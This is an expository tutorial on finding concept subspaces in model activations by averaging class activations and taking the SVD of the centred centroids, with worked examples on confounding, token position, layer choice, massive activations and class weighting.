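# Finding concept subspaces in model activations from class centroids and their singular value decomposition

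## What the method does and the terms it needs

A neural network turns its input, such as text, speech or an image, into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Interpretability research tries to find where in these numbers a given concept is encoded. Some concepts, such as the language of a text, the digit in an image or the emotion in a sentence, take one of a few separate values. A simple way to look for such a concept is to average the lists for each value and find the directions along which the averages differ most. Those directions span the centroid subspace, which researchers commonly treat as the part of the network's internal space that encodes the concept.

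Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this for language. They took 7,500 competition mathematics problems in English, together with machine translations of each into ten more languages, and ran them through four open-weight language models of seven to nine billion parameters. For every prompt they recorded the vector of numbers that the model had computed at the last token. Averaging over the problems gave one mean vector for English, one for Swahili, one for Thai and so on, eleven in all. Because every language has the same problems, their mathematical content contributes about equally to each mean, and most of what still separates the means should come from language. (Translation also changes the wording and the way the text splits into tokens, so Punglia and colleagues speak of "language-associated variation" and avoid calling it pure language.)

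Two points lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and eleven lie in a flat of at most ten dimensions. So even if the vectors have thousands of entries, ten directions are enough to describe every difference among the eleven averages.

### Activations, classes and subspaces

The models in this example are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models, has 28 layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. An *activation*, written $h$, is the vector of $d$ numbers at one layer and one token position. The method also applies to models of other kinds of data. In the speech model HuBERT, an activation has 768 numbers and belongs to a short frame of audio.

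A *categorical concept* is a concept with a set of separate values. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, define a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable, so profession, grammatical category and the identity of a speaker all qualify. Each value is a *class*, and $C$ is the number of classes. French is one class of the concept language, and $C = 11$ in the example above. The *centroid* of a class is the mean of its activations:

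$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{h \in c} h ,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$. Some papers call it the class-conditional mean.

A *linear subspace* is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat that passes through the origin, the point where all $d$ numbers are zero. An *affine subspace* is a linear subspace shifted by a fixed vector, the *offset*. The flat through the eleven language centroids is affine because it need not pass through the origin. Subtracting the mean of the centroids from each centroid shifts the flat so that it does, and the centroids are then called *centred*.

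*Orthogonal projection* finds the point in a subspace nearest to a given activation $h$. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of $h$ is $UU^\top h$. The remainder, $h - UU^\top h$, is perpendicular to the subspace. Researchers who "remove" a concept by orthogonal projection keep this remainder and discard the projection. For an affine subspace with offset $\mu$, the nearest point is $\mu + UU^\top(h-\mu)$.

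### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into simple pieces and sorts them by size. Here the matrix, $M$, has the centred centroids as its columns, so it has $d$ rows and $C$ columns:

$$M = U\Sigma V^\top .$$

The columns $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of activations. The first points along the line on which the centroids spread out most, and each later one points along the line of greatest spread perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the sum of the squared coordinates of the centred centroids along $u_i$. If $\sigma_1$ is 10 and $\sigma_2$ is 1, the centroids have a hundred times as much squared spread along $u_1$ as along $u_2$. The centred centroid of class $c$ has coordinate $\sigma_i V_{ci}$ along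 $u_i$, where $V_{ci}$ is an entry of the matrix $V$.

Subtracting the common mean from each column makes the columns of $M$ sum to zero, so each column equals minus the sum of the others. At most $C-1$ columns are therefore linearly independent, and at most $C-1$ singular values are nonzero. The *rank* $r$ is the number of directions we choose to keep, and the *centroid subspace* is the span of $u_1, \dots, u_r$.

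### Scatter between classes and within them

Two activations can differ because they belong to different classes, or because examples of a single class vary among themselves. An identity from classical statistics separates the two contributions exactly. Let $N$ be the number of activations and $\mu$ their overall mean. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{h\in c}(h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{h\in c}(h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^\top}_{\text{within-class}} + \underbrace{\sum_{c}\frac{n_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top}_{\text{between-class}} .$$

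Howland, Jeon and Park (2003) give the short proof in *Structure Preserving Dimension Reduction for Clustered Text Data*, using sums instead of averages. They write $h-\mu$ as $(h-\mu_c)+(\mu_c-\mu)$ and multiply out. The cross terms contain the sum of $h-\mu_c$ over a class, which is zero because $\mu_c$ is the class mean.

The centroid method keeps the between-class term and ignores the within-class term. When all classes have the same number of examples, the between-class scatter equals $MM^\top/C$, which is $U\Sigma^2U^\top/C$. The singular directions of $M$ are then the principal components of the between-class scatter, the directions in which it is largest. (Unequal classes force a choice of weights.)

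Suppose there are four activations with two numbers each, where the French ones are (2, 6) and (2, −6) and the German ones are (−2, 6) and (−2, −6). The centroids are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the overall mean is (0, 0). The between-class scatter is 4 along the first axis and 0 along the second, while the within-class scatter is 0 along the first and 36 along the second. The centroid method therefore returns the first axis. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) ignores class and looks for the directions of greatest total scatter, so it would put the second axis first, even though that axis does not distinguish French from German.

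If the two French activations are instead (12, 6) and (−8, −6), their centroid is still (2, 0), so $M$ is unchanged. The method therefore returns the same direction with the same singular value, even though one French activation now lies far on the German side. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), an older, related method, is sensitive to this change because it selects directions with a large ratio of between-class to within-class scatter.

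In real data, too, the directions of largest variation can miss differences between classes, though less starkly. Kim, Howland and Park (2005), in *Dimension Reduction in Text Classification with Support Vector Machines*, classified documents from the MEDLINE medical database into five classes. They took an SVD of all the training documents without using the class labels, then trained a support vector machine (a standard classifier) on the leading directions. Its accuracy was 79.1 per cent with five directions and 87.6 per cent with a hundred, compared with 88.9 per cent on the full vectors. Some of what distinguished the classes evidently lay outside the first five directions.

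### Two classes give a difference of means

With two classes the whole apparatus collapses into a subtraction. Let $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_2$. The common mean of the centroids is $(\mu_1+\mu_2)/2$, so the centred centroids are $\delta/2$ and $-\delta/2$, and

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\,\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has one singular direction, $u_1 = \delta/\lVert\delta\rVert$, with singular value $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sqrt{2}$. In the French and German example, $\delta$ is (4, 0), so the direction is (1, 0) and the singular value is about 2.83.

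The SVD of the centred centroid matrix $M$ gives the same directions as an SVD of the differences of means between all pairs of classes, so it extends the difference of means to more than two classes. Eleven languages, for example, have 55 pairwise differences. The sum of $(\mu_i-\mu_j)(\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top$ over all pairs equals $C$ times $MM^\top$, so stacking the differences in a matrix and taking its SVD only multiplies the singular values by $\sqrt{C}$.

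### Where the method comes from

The earliest precursor of the method is discriminant analysis. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, separated species of iris by finding the weighted sum of four flower measurements with the largest difference between species means relative to the standard deviation within species. *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements* (Fisher, 1938) lists the sexes and more or less desirable plants among the classes that such a function can distinguish. C. R. Rao developed the theory for several groups in the 1940s. Biologists later adopted a version called between-group principal component analysis, which omits the division by within-group variation. They compute principal components from the group means and project the individual specimens onto them. The centroid method applies the same procedure to model activations.

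Text retrieval researchers developed a similar method for practical reasons. Classical discriminant analysis has to invert the within-class scatter matrix, which Howland and colleagues note has no inverse when there are more terms than documents. Kim and colleagues had 22,095 terms and 1,250 training documents. *Lower dimensional representation of text data based on centroids and least squares* (Park, Jeon and Rosen, 2003) avoids the inversion by using only the centroids. The Orthogonal Centroid algorithm, which both Howland and colleagues and Kim and colleagues describe, computes perpendicular unit vectors with the same span as the class centroids and represents each document by its coordinates along them. It does not centre the centroids first, so five classes give five dimensions instead of the four that centring would give.

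Researchers also found low-rank subspaces for categories in word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier language technology assigned to words. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, computed the SVD of the uncentred vectors for words in one category, such as countries or musical instruments. The first direction alone captured on average between 42 and 67 per cent of the length of held-out vectors, depending on the category or word relation, and all the held-out members of a category fell on its positive side. The resemblance to the centroid method is partly superficial, because Lee's first direction describes what the members of one category have in common, whereas centring removes what the classes have in common and leaves their differences.

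Researchers in two fields began applying the method to neural activations at about the same time. In *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, first presented at a conference in 2022, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied models that turn sentences in many languages into vectors. These vectors tend to cluster by language, which makes it harder to find sentences with the same meaning in another language. Xie and colleagues averaged the vectors of 10,000 web sentences per language, separated out one component common to all the averages and applied SVD to what remained. Unlike the mathematics problems of Punglia and colleagues, these sentences were not translations of one another, so the averages could reflect differences in subject matter as well as language. Deleting the resulting subspace still raised the model mBERT's accuracy at finding a sentence's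 translation from 37.5 to 44.6 per cent over 36 languages.

The other field was speech. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, examined models that learn by predicting upcoming audio. They averaged the activations of all frames from each of 40 speakers, did the same for each of 39 phones (individual speech sounds), and ran PCA on the two sets of averages separately. In the largest model, the top 20 speaker directions had an average similarity of only 0.13 to their nearest phone directions, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. They also tried PCA on the individual frames, but this took far more computation and gave no clear pattern, and they concluded that averaging seemed necessary to overcome the noise. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of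 speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, extended the analysis to other speech models and referred to phone and speaker "centroids".

### Names in use

The method has no settled name. Naowarat and colleagues call it *centroid principal component analysis*, or CPCA, and credit it to Liu and colleagues. Punglia and colleagues call their version *MEAN-SVD* and trace it through Xie and colleagues to 2020 work by Piratla and colleagues on domain generalisation, the problem of making a model work on kinds of data absent from its training. MEAN-SVD adds a step that makes the common component perpendicular to the subspace. *DiffMean* is the difference between the means of two classes, and *pairwise DiffMean* applies it to each pair of classes. The similar-looking *DIFFPCA*, also from Punglia and colleagues, is a different method. It keeps a separate set of differences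 for every problem instead of averaging over problems first, so it can yield more than ten directions for eleven languages.

Some papers also use the terms "language subspace" or "speaker subspace". Using these names assumes that the subspace captures the concept, which has to be tested. Under the definition that Naowarat and colleagues give, any subspace may count as a concept subspace, and its quality has to be measured. When Punglia and colleagues removed their ten directions and trained new classifiers on what was left, the classifiers still identified the language almost perfectly, so information about the language remained outside those directions. The term "centroid subspace" refers only to the directions in which the class averages differ, which is what the method computes.

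### The order of the procedure

1. Choose examples that differ in the concept and as little as possible in anything else, and record their activations at a chosen layer and token position.
2. Average the activations of each class.
3. Subtract the common mean and take the SVD of the centred centroid matrix.
4. Decide how many directions to keep.
5. Check the geometric assumptions, above all that the classes differ in where their centroids lie.
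6. Interpret the directions from the positions of the classes along them.
7. Compare the subspace with the results of LDA and of linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict the class from activations.
8. Remove or alter the part of the activations inside the subspace, then measure what class information survives and how the model's output changes.

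## Choosing the examples and computing the centroids

A centroid is an average of activations, so it is easy to compute. What it represents depends on which examples we average and where in the model we read their activations. SVD cannot correct a bad choice of either, because the centroids are its only input.

### What an average cancels

Suppose every activation is the sum of four parts:

$$h = m + a_c + b_t + \varepsilon .$$

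The vector $m$ is common to all examples, $a_c$ depends on the class, $b_t$ depends on the topic of the text, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation that averages to zero within each class. With enough examples, the difference between the French and German centroids is

$$\mu_F-\mu_G = (a_F-a_G) + \sum_t \big[\,p(t\mid F)-p(t\mid G)\,\big]\,b_t ,$$

where $p(t\mid F)$ is the share of French examples that have topic $t$. The sum is zero if the two languages have the same mix of topics. Otherwise topic enters the difference, and more examples of the same kind do not help, since they shrink only the contribution of $\varepsilon$. Statisticians call a variable like topic a *nuisance variable*, and say that it is *confounded* with language when its mix differs between languages.

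Suppose each activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for French and −1 for German, and the second is +3 for cooking and −3 for law.

| Share of texts about cooking | French centroid | German centroid | Difference | Cosine with the language axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French 100%, German 0% | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | (2, 6) | 0.32 |
| French 60%, German 40% | (1, 0.6) | (−1, −0.6) | (2, 1.2) | 0.86 |
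| 90% in both | (1, 2.4) | (−1, 2.4) | (2, 0) | 1.00 |

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If all the French texts are about cooking and all the German ones about law, the supposed language direction mostly captures the difference in topic. Even the 60/40 imbalance tilts it by 31 degrees. In the last row, nearly all the texts are about cooking, but this does no harm because the proportion is the same in both languages.

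Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, produced this kind of confounding on purpose. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering (changing a model's output by adding a vector to its activations). For each concept they computed the class mean minus the mean of all class means, which is one column of the centred centroid matrix, first with the natural mix of topics and then with about 90 per cent of the examples from a single topic. With the skewed examples, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the natural mix. Removing the topic component from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so topic was very probably the cause. This fix only works if the confounding variable is known and the examples are labelled for it.

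Parallel data, such as the translated mathematics problems of Punglia and colleagues, avoid the problem without topic labels, because the mix of topics is the same in every language, as is anything else that translation preserves. For concepts other than language, the equivalent is a set of minimal pairs. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied negation with 150 sentence pairs per language, where the two sentences in each pair differ only in whether the verb is negated.

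This design leaves two kinds of nuisance variation. The first is whatever the translation or edit itself changes. In the mathematics data, every language except English is machine-translated, so any trace of machine translation separates English from the other ten. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the mean differences for six prompt attributes lay largely along one line. That line accounted for at least 68 per cent of their variation in every model. The paper attributes this to a shared signal that someone had modified the prompt. Such a signal cancels if all the classes are modified in the same way, but not if one of them is an unmodified baseline.

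The second is an interaction, where the effect of language depends on the topic. The formula above has no term for this. With parallel data, the average interaction becomes part of the language difference, so centroids computed from mathematics problems describe how languages differ in mathematical text and may not describe how they differ in recipes.

### Subtracting within each problem

Parallel data also allow us to compare the languages one problem at a time, which the DIFFPCA method of Punglia and colleagues does separately at each layer. Let $h_i^\ell$ be the activation for problem $i$ in language $\ell$, and let $L$ be the number of languages.

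1. Average each problem over its translations: $\bar h_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell h_i^\ell$.
2. Subtract this average: $R_i^\ell = h_i^\ell - \bar h_i$. Whatever the translations share drops out.
3. Divide each residual by its length, $z_i^\ell = R_i^\ell / \lVert R_i^\ell\rVert$, with a tiny floor on the length to avoid division by zero.
4. Subtract the mean of all the $z_i^\ell$, stack them in a matrix and keep its leading $r$ principal components.

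The third step gives every residual equal weight, so a few unusually large activations cannot dominate the fit.

For example, one problem might have activation (11, 5) in French and (9, 5) in German, so its residuals are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A second problem has activation (4, 7) in French and (−2, −1) in German, so its residuals are (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which become (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) after normalisation. DIFFPCA returns (0.89, 0.45) as its first direction, halfway between the directions of the two problems. The French and German centroids are (7.5, 6) and (3.5, 2), and their difference gives the direction (0.71, 0.71). This is closer to the second problem's direction because that problem's French and German activations are five times as far apart as the first's.

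DIFFPCA also finds a second direction here, with a quarter of the squared spread of the first, whereas two centroids can give only one. A language's centred centroid is exactly the average of its unnormalised residuals, so movements in opposite directions cancel before the decomposition. In DIFFPCA these movements add up, because PCA sums their squares. This can recover an effect of language that varies from problem to problem, but it can also pick up chance wording in individual translations.

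The choice between DIFFPCA and the language means made a modest difference. At a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, ten DIFFPCA directions captured 47.9 per cent of the squared length of the differences between translations of held-out problems, compared with 43.1 per cent for ten directions from the language means. DIFFPCA is fitted to differences within problems, so it should have some advantage on this measure.

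### Which classes, and how many examples

The centroid subspace captures only differences among the classes in the data. If Swahili is missing, the method cannot find a direction that only separates Swahili from the other languages. A dataset can include every digit or day of the week, but not every animal or plant. For open-ended concepts like these, *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for concepts with many values, repeated each analysis on ten subsets of the classes. Five subsets left out a whole category, such as one group of animals, and five left out individual members at random. This check is useful for any open-ended concept, because a subspace that changes greatly when a few classes are removed depends more on the choice of classes than on the concept.

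Some classes are tied to other concepts by definition, so no choice of examples can separate them. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad et al., 2026) applies the centroid method to two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on the product of the factors' last digits, 3 × 7 = 21. The only products of two single digits that end in 1 are 1, 21 and 81, so the centroid for answers ending in 1 is a weighted mean of the centroids for those three products. A subspace for the answer's last digit may therefore be part of the subspace for the product of the last digits.

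The number of examples per class varies widely between studies, from 7,500 per language for Punglia and colleagues to 100 sentences per animal or country for Appapogu and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues set a floor, and included a value only if the model correctly answered at least 30 problems with that value. Their reason was that smaller groups give unstable estimates of covariance, which they needed for later steps. (Sampling noise in the centroids themselves affects how many directions one can trust.)

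A floor can change which values of a concept are covered. The sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 199 possible values, but 0 and 198 can each be made from only one pair of numbers. Even if a model answered every problem correctly, 58 of the sums would have fewer than 30 problems, 29 at each end of the range. With a floor of 30, the study lost 58 to 78 values, depending on the model, so its subspace for the sum mainly describes the middle of the range. A floor of 20 would have removed 39 to 54 values, and a floor of 50 would have removed 98 to 125. The other five main addition concepts kept all their values at a floor of 30.

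One can also restrict the data to correct answers, as Kumar and colleagues did to study the geometry of successful computation. Pythia 6.9B answered 77 per cent of the addition problems correctly and Llama 3.1 8B more than 99 per cent, so the restriction discards far more of Pythia's data than of Llama's, and the discarded problems are probably not a random sample.

Even a large class can produce a short mean difference if the individual differences point in different directions. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their mean, (3, 0), has length 3. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, across datasets, individual activation differences had similar lengths but their means varied widely in length. With paired data, dividing the length of the mean difference by the average length of the individual differences is a useful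 check. A ratio close to 1 means that the pairs' differences point in similar directions, while a low ratio means that the centroids describe the typical example poorly.

### Token position

In the models discussed here, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position can reflect the whole prompt. Punglia and colleagues used this position. Kumar and colleagues read the activation at the final "=" of each problem, where earlier research had found that models assemble the answer. They added no line break after the "=" because the line break would have become the final token. Ending every prompt with the same token also prevents that token's identity from separating the classes.

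Appapogu and colleagues used the activation just before the concept word. They had GPT-5 write sentences ending in, for example, a country's name, and then removed the name. The centroid for Egypt therefore comes from contexts in which "Egypt" should come next. Nguyen and colleagues compared two positions, the first token of the negated verb and the last token of the sentence, which is usually a full stop. Xenos and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a prompt, which avoids choosing a position but mixes tokens that carry the concept with many that may not.

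A seemingly minor detail of the prompt template can substantially change the measured activations. The template of GLM-Z1, one of the four models that Punglia and colleagues studied, adds a "think" prefix that opens the model's reasoning. They compared the activation immediately before this prefix with the one at its end, using 64 problems in each of eleven languages. The mean cosine similarity was 0.645, and the average change was 0.865 times the length of the original activation.

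This does not tell us how far the language subspace moved, because if the prefix shifts the activations of all languages by the same vector, the shift cancels when the centroids are centred. The average cosines for the individual languages were similar, from 0.634 to 0.661, which is consistent with a common shift but does not establish one. Punglia and colleagues used the position after the prefix and did not test whether their results would hold before it. Computing the centroids at both positions and comparing the two subspaces would show how far the subspace moved.

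### Layer

The safest option is to fit a separate subspace at every layer, as Punglia and colleagues did, because this takes little compute and assumes nothing about where the concept is strongest. It also shows how much the choice of layer matters. The share of translation differences inside their ten-dimensional subspaces fell through the middle layers, reached its lowest point between 51 and 67 per cent of the way through the model, and rose again towards the output.

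Studies that examine fewer layers usually avoid the last ones. Kumar and colleagues used five layers at similar relative depths in each model, ending at layer 24 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 28 of 32 in Llama, because they expected activations in later layers to align mostly with the direction that produces the answer token. Appapogu and colleagues used one middle-to-late layer per model because they considered meaning well formed there. They also needed layers for which other researchers had released the tools they wanted to compare.

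Nguyen and colleagues tried layers from 10 to 55 per cent of the way through each model and kept the combination of layer and token position at which adding or subtracting the negation direction worked best in English. Choosing a layer by its results favours one that happened to work on the sentences used for the choice, so they measured final performance on different sentences. The same precaution applies when choosing the layer where the centroids separate most cleanly.

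### Rescaling and the answer's readout direction

Activations usually grow longer from layer to layer. Over the five layers that Kumar and colleagues examined, the mean length grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. Singular values grow with it, so a larger singular value at a later layer does not by itself mean that the classes are better separated. Kumar and colleagues ran every analysis under three settings:

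- *Off* leaves the activations unchanged.
- *Answer* removes the unembedding direction of the answer token. This is the direction along which the model's final step reads off the score for that token. Near the output, activations align with it, and one could mistake this alignment for the geometry of a concept.
- *Norm* divides each activation by its length, so that differences in overall scale cannot affect the centroids.

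The best setting depends on the question. If a concept affects the length of the activations, *norm* discards that information. The *answer* setting matters most for concepts that the answer token determines, such as the last digit of the answer. In this study the choice had little effect on one of the main results. The test attributed 18, 20 and 19 per cent of geometric shapes to the concept itself under the three settings.

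### A few very large dimensions

Scale can also be a problem within a single activation, because in many language models a few of the $d$ coordinates are far larger than the rest. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call these *massive activations* and confirm how they arise in six models from four families. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Activations with such outliers are strongly *anisotropic*, meaning that most of their variance lies along very few directions.

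Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of activation variance in the first principal component at the middle layer of ten models, using every token in a large sample of Wikipedia text. The share ranged from 70 per cent in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced it from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Skipping the first token is therefore a sensible default, but it does not solve the problem in every model.

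Centring removes a large coordinate that is the same for every class, so such a coordinate does not harm the centroid method. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that once a massive activation has emerged, its direction and size stay nearly the same across inputs and through the middle layers, which is somewhat encouraging. But even a small difference between classes may be a problem. Suppose the French centroid is (8000, 1) and the German one is (7960, −1), where the first coordinate is the outlier and the second encodes language. The outlier differs by only half a per cent, yet the difference of the centroids is (40, 2), and 99.75 per cent of its squared length lies along the outlier. Dividing each vector by its length would help here, because it makes the outlier almost exactly 1 in both and leaves language as the main difference. This may fail if there are two or more outlier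 coordinates and their ratio differs between the languages.

Averaging over all the tokens in a prompt lets such a difference affect the centroids directly. If only the first token has the value 8,000, it contributes 400 to the average of a 20-token prompt and 320 to that of a 25-token prompt. A language that the model splits into more tokens then gets a different centroid even if its activations are otherwise the same.

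The first check is to examine the squared entries of each singular direction, which sum to 1. If one or two coordinates account for almost all of the total, the direction probably reflects an outlier. One can then use activations from a later token, or remove the dominant component before averaging, as Delisle and Tan did before training their models of the activations. Removal also deletes any class information along that component, so the centroids are worth computing both with and without it.

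## Centring, weighting and factorising the centroids

Published versions of the method differ mainly in what they subtract from the centroids and how they weight them before the SVD. These choices can change which direction comes first and, if one keeps fewer than $C-1$ directions, they can also change the subspace.

### The algorithm line by line

Write $\mathbf 1$ for a column of $C$ ones, and assume that $d$ is larger than $C$, as it nearly always is.

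1. Stack the $N$ activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ ($N\times d$).
2. Average the rows of each class and place the centroids side by side: $W=[\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C]$ ($d\times C$).
3. Compute the common mean of the centroids: $\bar\mu=\frac1C W\mathbf 1$ ($d\times 1$).
4. Subtract it from every column: $M=W-\bar\mu\mathbf 1^\top$ ($d\times C$).
5. Take the SVD $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ is $d\times C$ and both $\Sigma$ and $V$ are $C\times C$.
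6. Keep the first $r$ columns of $U$, with $r\le C-1$, as $U_r$ ($d\times r$).
7. Return $U_r$ and $\bar\mu$. The coordinates of an activation $h$ are $z=U_r^\top(h-\bar\mu)$ ($r\times 1$).

The computation is cheap. In the three models that Kumar and colleagues studied, $d$ is 4,096, so for the ten digits $M$ has 40,960 entries. The between-class scatter matrix would have almost 17 million, but the SVD of $M$ gives its principal components without anyone having to build it. (NumPy's SVD function returns a full $d\times d$ matrix $U$ by default. Setting `full_matrices=False` gives the smaller one.)

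Kumar and colleagues stack the centroids as rows, which transposes $M$ and swaps the roles of $U$ and $V$, so the directions in activation space are the right singular vectors. If the extracted vectors have $C$ entries instead of $d$, they are the wrong set of singular vectors.

The rest of this section uses four invented centroids with four numbers each:

| Class | Centroid |
|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1, 0, 10) |
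| dog | (2, −1, 0, 10) |
| car | (−2, 0, 1, 10) |
| bus | (−2, 0, −1, 10) |

The first coordinate separates animals from vehicles, the second separates cat from dog, and the third separates car from bus. The fourth is 10 for every class.

### Why the common mean has to go

In this example the rows of $W$ are perpendicular, so the singular directions are the coordinate axes, and each squared singular value is the sum of the squared entries in one row. Without centring, these values are 400, 16, 2 and 2. The fourth axis comes first, with 95 per cent of the total, although it does not distinguish between the classes. Keeping only that direction would preserve only the common mean.

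The common mean is (0, 0, 0, 10), and subtracting it gives

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&-2&-2\\1&-1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared singular values are now 16, 2, 2 and 0, and the direction that separates animals from vehicles comes first. (The tie between the two values of 2 means that the SVD fixes the plane of the second and third axes but not the axes themselves.)

The zero singular value arises because the columns of a centred matrix sum to zero, so one column is always redundant and the rank is at most $C-1$. Equivalently, $M\mathbf 1=0$, so $\mathbf 1$, scaled to unit length, is a right singular vector with singular value zero. The right singular vectors with nonzero singular values are perpendicular to it, so the entries of each sum to zero. The coordinates of the classes along the corresponding axis therefore sum to zero too. Along the first axis, for example, they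 are 2, 2, −2 and −2.

Skipping the centring and discarding the first uncentred direction works here only because the common mean is perpendicular to every difference between classes. Suppose we add 3 to the second coordinate of all four centroids, so that cat becomes (2, 4, 0, 10) and dog (2, 2, 0, 10). The differences between the classes stay the same, and so does $M$, but the uncentred squared singular values become about 436, 16, 2 and 1.8. The direction that separates cat from dog is now last, and it tilts 17 degrees away from the second axis because it must be perpendicular to the first direction, which now lies partly along that axis.

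Some versions of the method don't centre the centroids. Naowarat and colleagues describe their centroid estimator, CPCA, as taking the span of the centroid matrix, and they mention no centring step, although principal component analysis normally includes one. Without centring, the subspace can have $C$ dimensions, one more than with centring, as in the Orthogonal Centroid algorithm. The extra dimension comes from the common mean, so removing this larger subspace also removes a component that all the classes share.

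### Weighting the classes

The algorithm above gives every class the same weight. Kumar and colleagues instead weight each centred centroid by the square root of its class share, $\pi_c=n_c/N$. They also subtract the overall mean of the activations, $\mu=\sum_c\pi_c\mu_c$, which gives large classes more influence than small ones. With the centroids as columns, the weighted matrix is

$$A=\big[\sqrt{\pi_1}\,(\mu_1-\mu),\;\dots,\;\sqrt{\pi_C}\,(\mu_C-\mu)\big].$$

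Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose adds up the outer products of its columns, so

$$AA^\top=\sum_c \pi_c(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top .$$

The right-hand side is the between-class scatter defined earlier, so the left singular vectors of $A$ are the scatter's eigenvectors and the squared singular values are its eigenvalues. The square root is needed because forming $AA^\top$ squares every weight.

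Now suppose that cats and dogs each make up 40 per cent of the examples, and cars and buses 10 per cent each. The overall mean moves towards the animals, to (1.2, 0, 0, 10). The animals are then 0.8 from the mean along the first axis and the vehicles 3.2, which gives an eigenvalue of $0.8\times0.8^2+0.2\times3.2^2=2.56$. The other two eigenvalues are $0.8\times1^2=0.8$ for cat against dog and $0.2\times1^2=0.2$ for car against bus.

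| Each centred centroid multiplied by | Animals against vehicles | Cat against dog | Car against bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt C$ (equal weights) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\sqrt{\pi_c}$ | 2.56 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $\pi_c$ | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

With equal weights, the cat–dog and car–bus directions have the same eigenvalue. With the class shares as weights, the cat–dog eigenvalue is four times as large, so a fit with two directions keeps the cat–dog direction and drops the car–bus one. The four centroids are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how many examples of each class someone collected. A more extreme imbalance can change even the first direction. If cats and dogs each make up 48 per cent of the examples and cars and buses 2 per cent each, the eigenvalues are 0.61, 0.96 and 0.04 in the order of the table, and the cat–dog direction comes first.

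The last row of the table belongs to an estimator from research on concept erasure, which Naowarat and colleagues call COV. It takes the covariance between the activations and the class labels, where each label is a list of $C$ numbers with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Written out, the column for class $c$ is

$$\mathbb E[h\,y_c]-\mathbb E[h]\,\mathbb E[y_c]=\pi_c\mu_c-\pi_c\mu=\pi_c(\mu_c-\mu).$$

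COV is therefore the centroid method with a heavier weighting, even though it isn't defined in terms of centroids. The SVD squares the shares, so the cat–dog direction is now sixteen times as large as the car–bus direction.

Giving small classes less weight limits the noise they add to the scatter. The estimated centroid of class $c$ differs from the true one by noise with covariance $S_c/n_c$, where $S_c$ is the covariance within that class. With the weight $\pi_c=n_c/N$, this noise contributes roughly $S_c/N$ to the scatter, however small the class is. With equal weights it contributes roughly $S_c/(C n_c)$, so a class with 30 examples adds more than three times as much noise as one with 100. This matters for the sums that Kumar and colleagues studied, since 100 problems have the sum 99 but only 30 have the sum 29. They say they chose the weights to limit the influence of values with few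 problems.

Equal weights are better when the class frequencies only reflect how the data was collected and each class has enough examples for a stable average. Weighting by class size would give a language more influence on the subspace just because its texts were easier to find. When every class has the same number of examples, as in the data of Punglia and colleagues, the two schemes give the same directions.

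The centroids and their mean must use the same class weights. If we weight by $\sqrt{\pi_c}$ but subtract the unweighted mean (0, 0, 0, 10), the first value in the 40/40/10/10 example is 4 instead of 2.56. The extra 1.44 is the squared distance between the two means and is not part of the classes' spread around their weighted mean.

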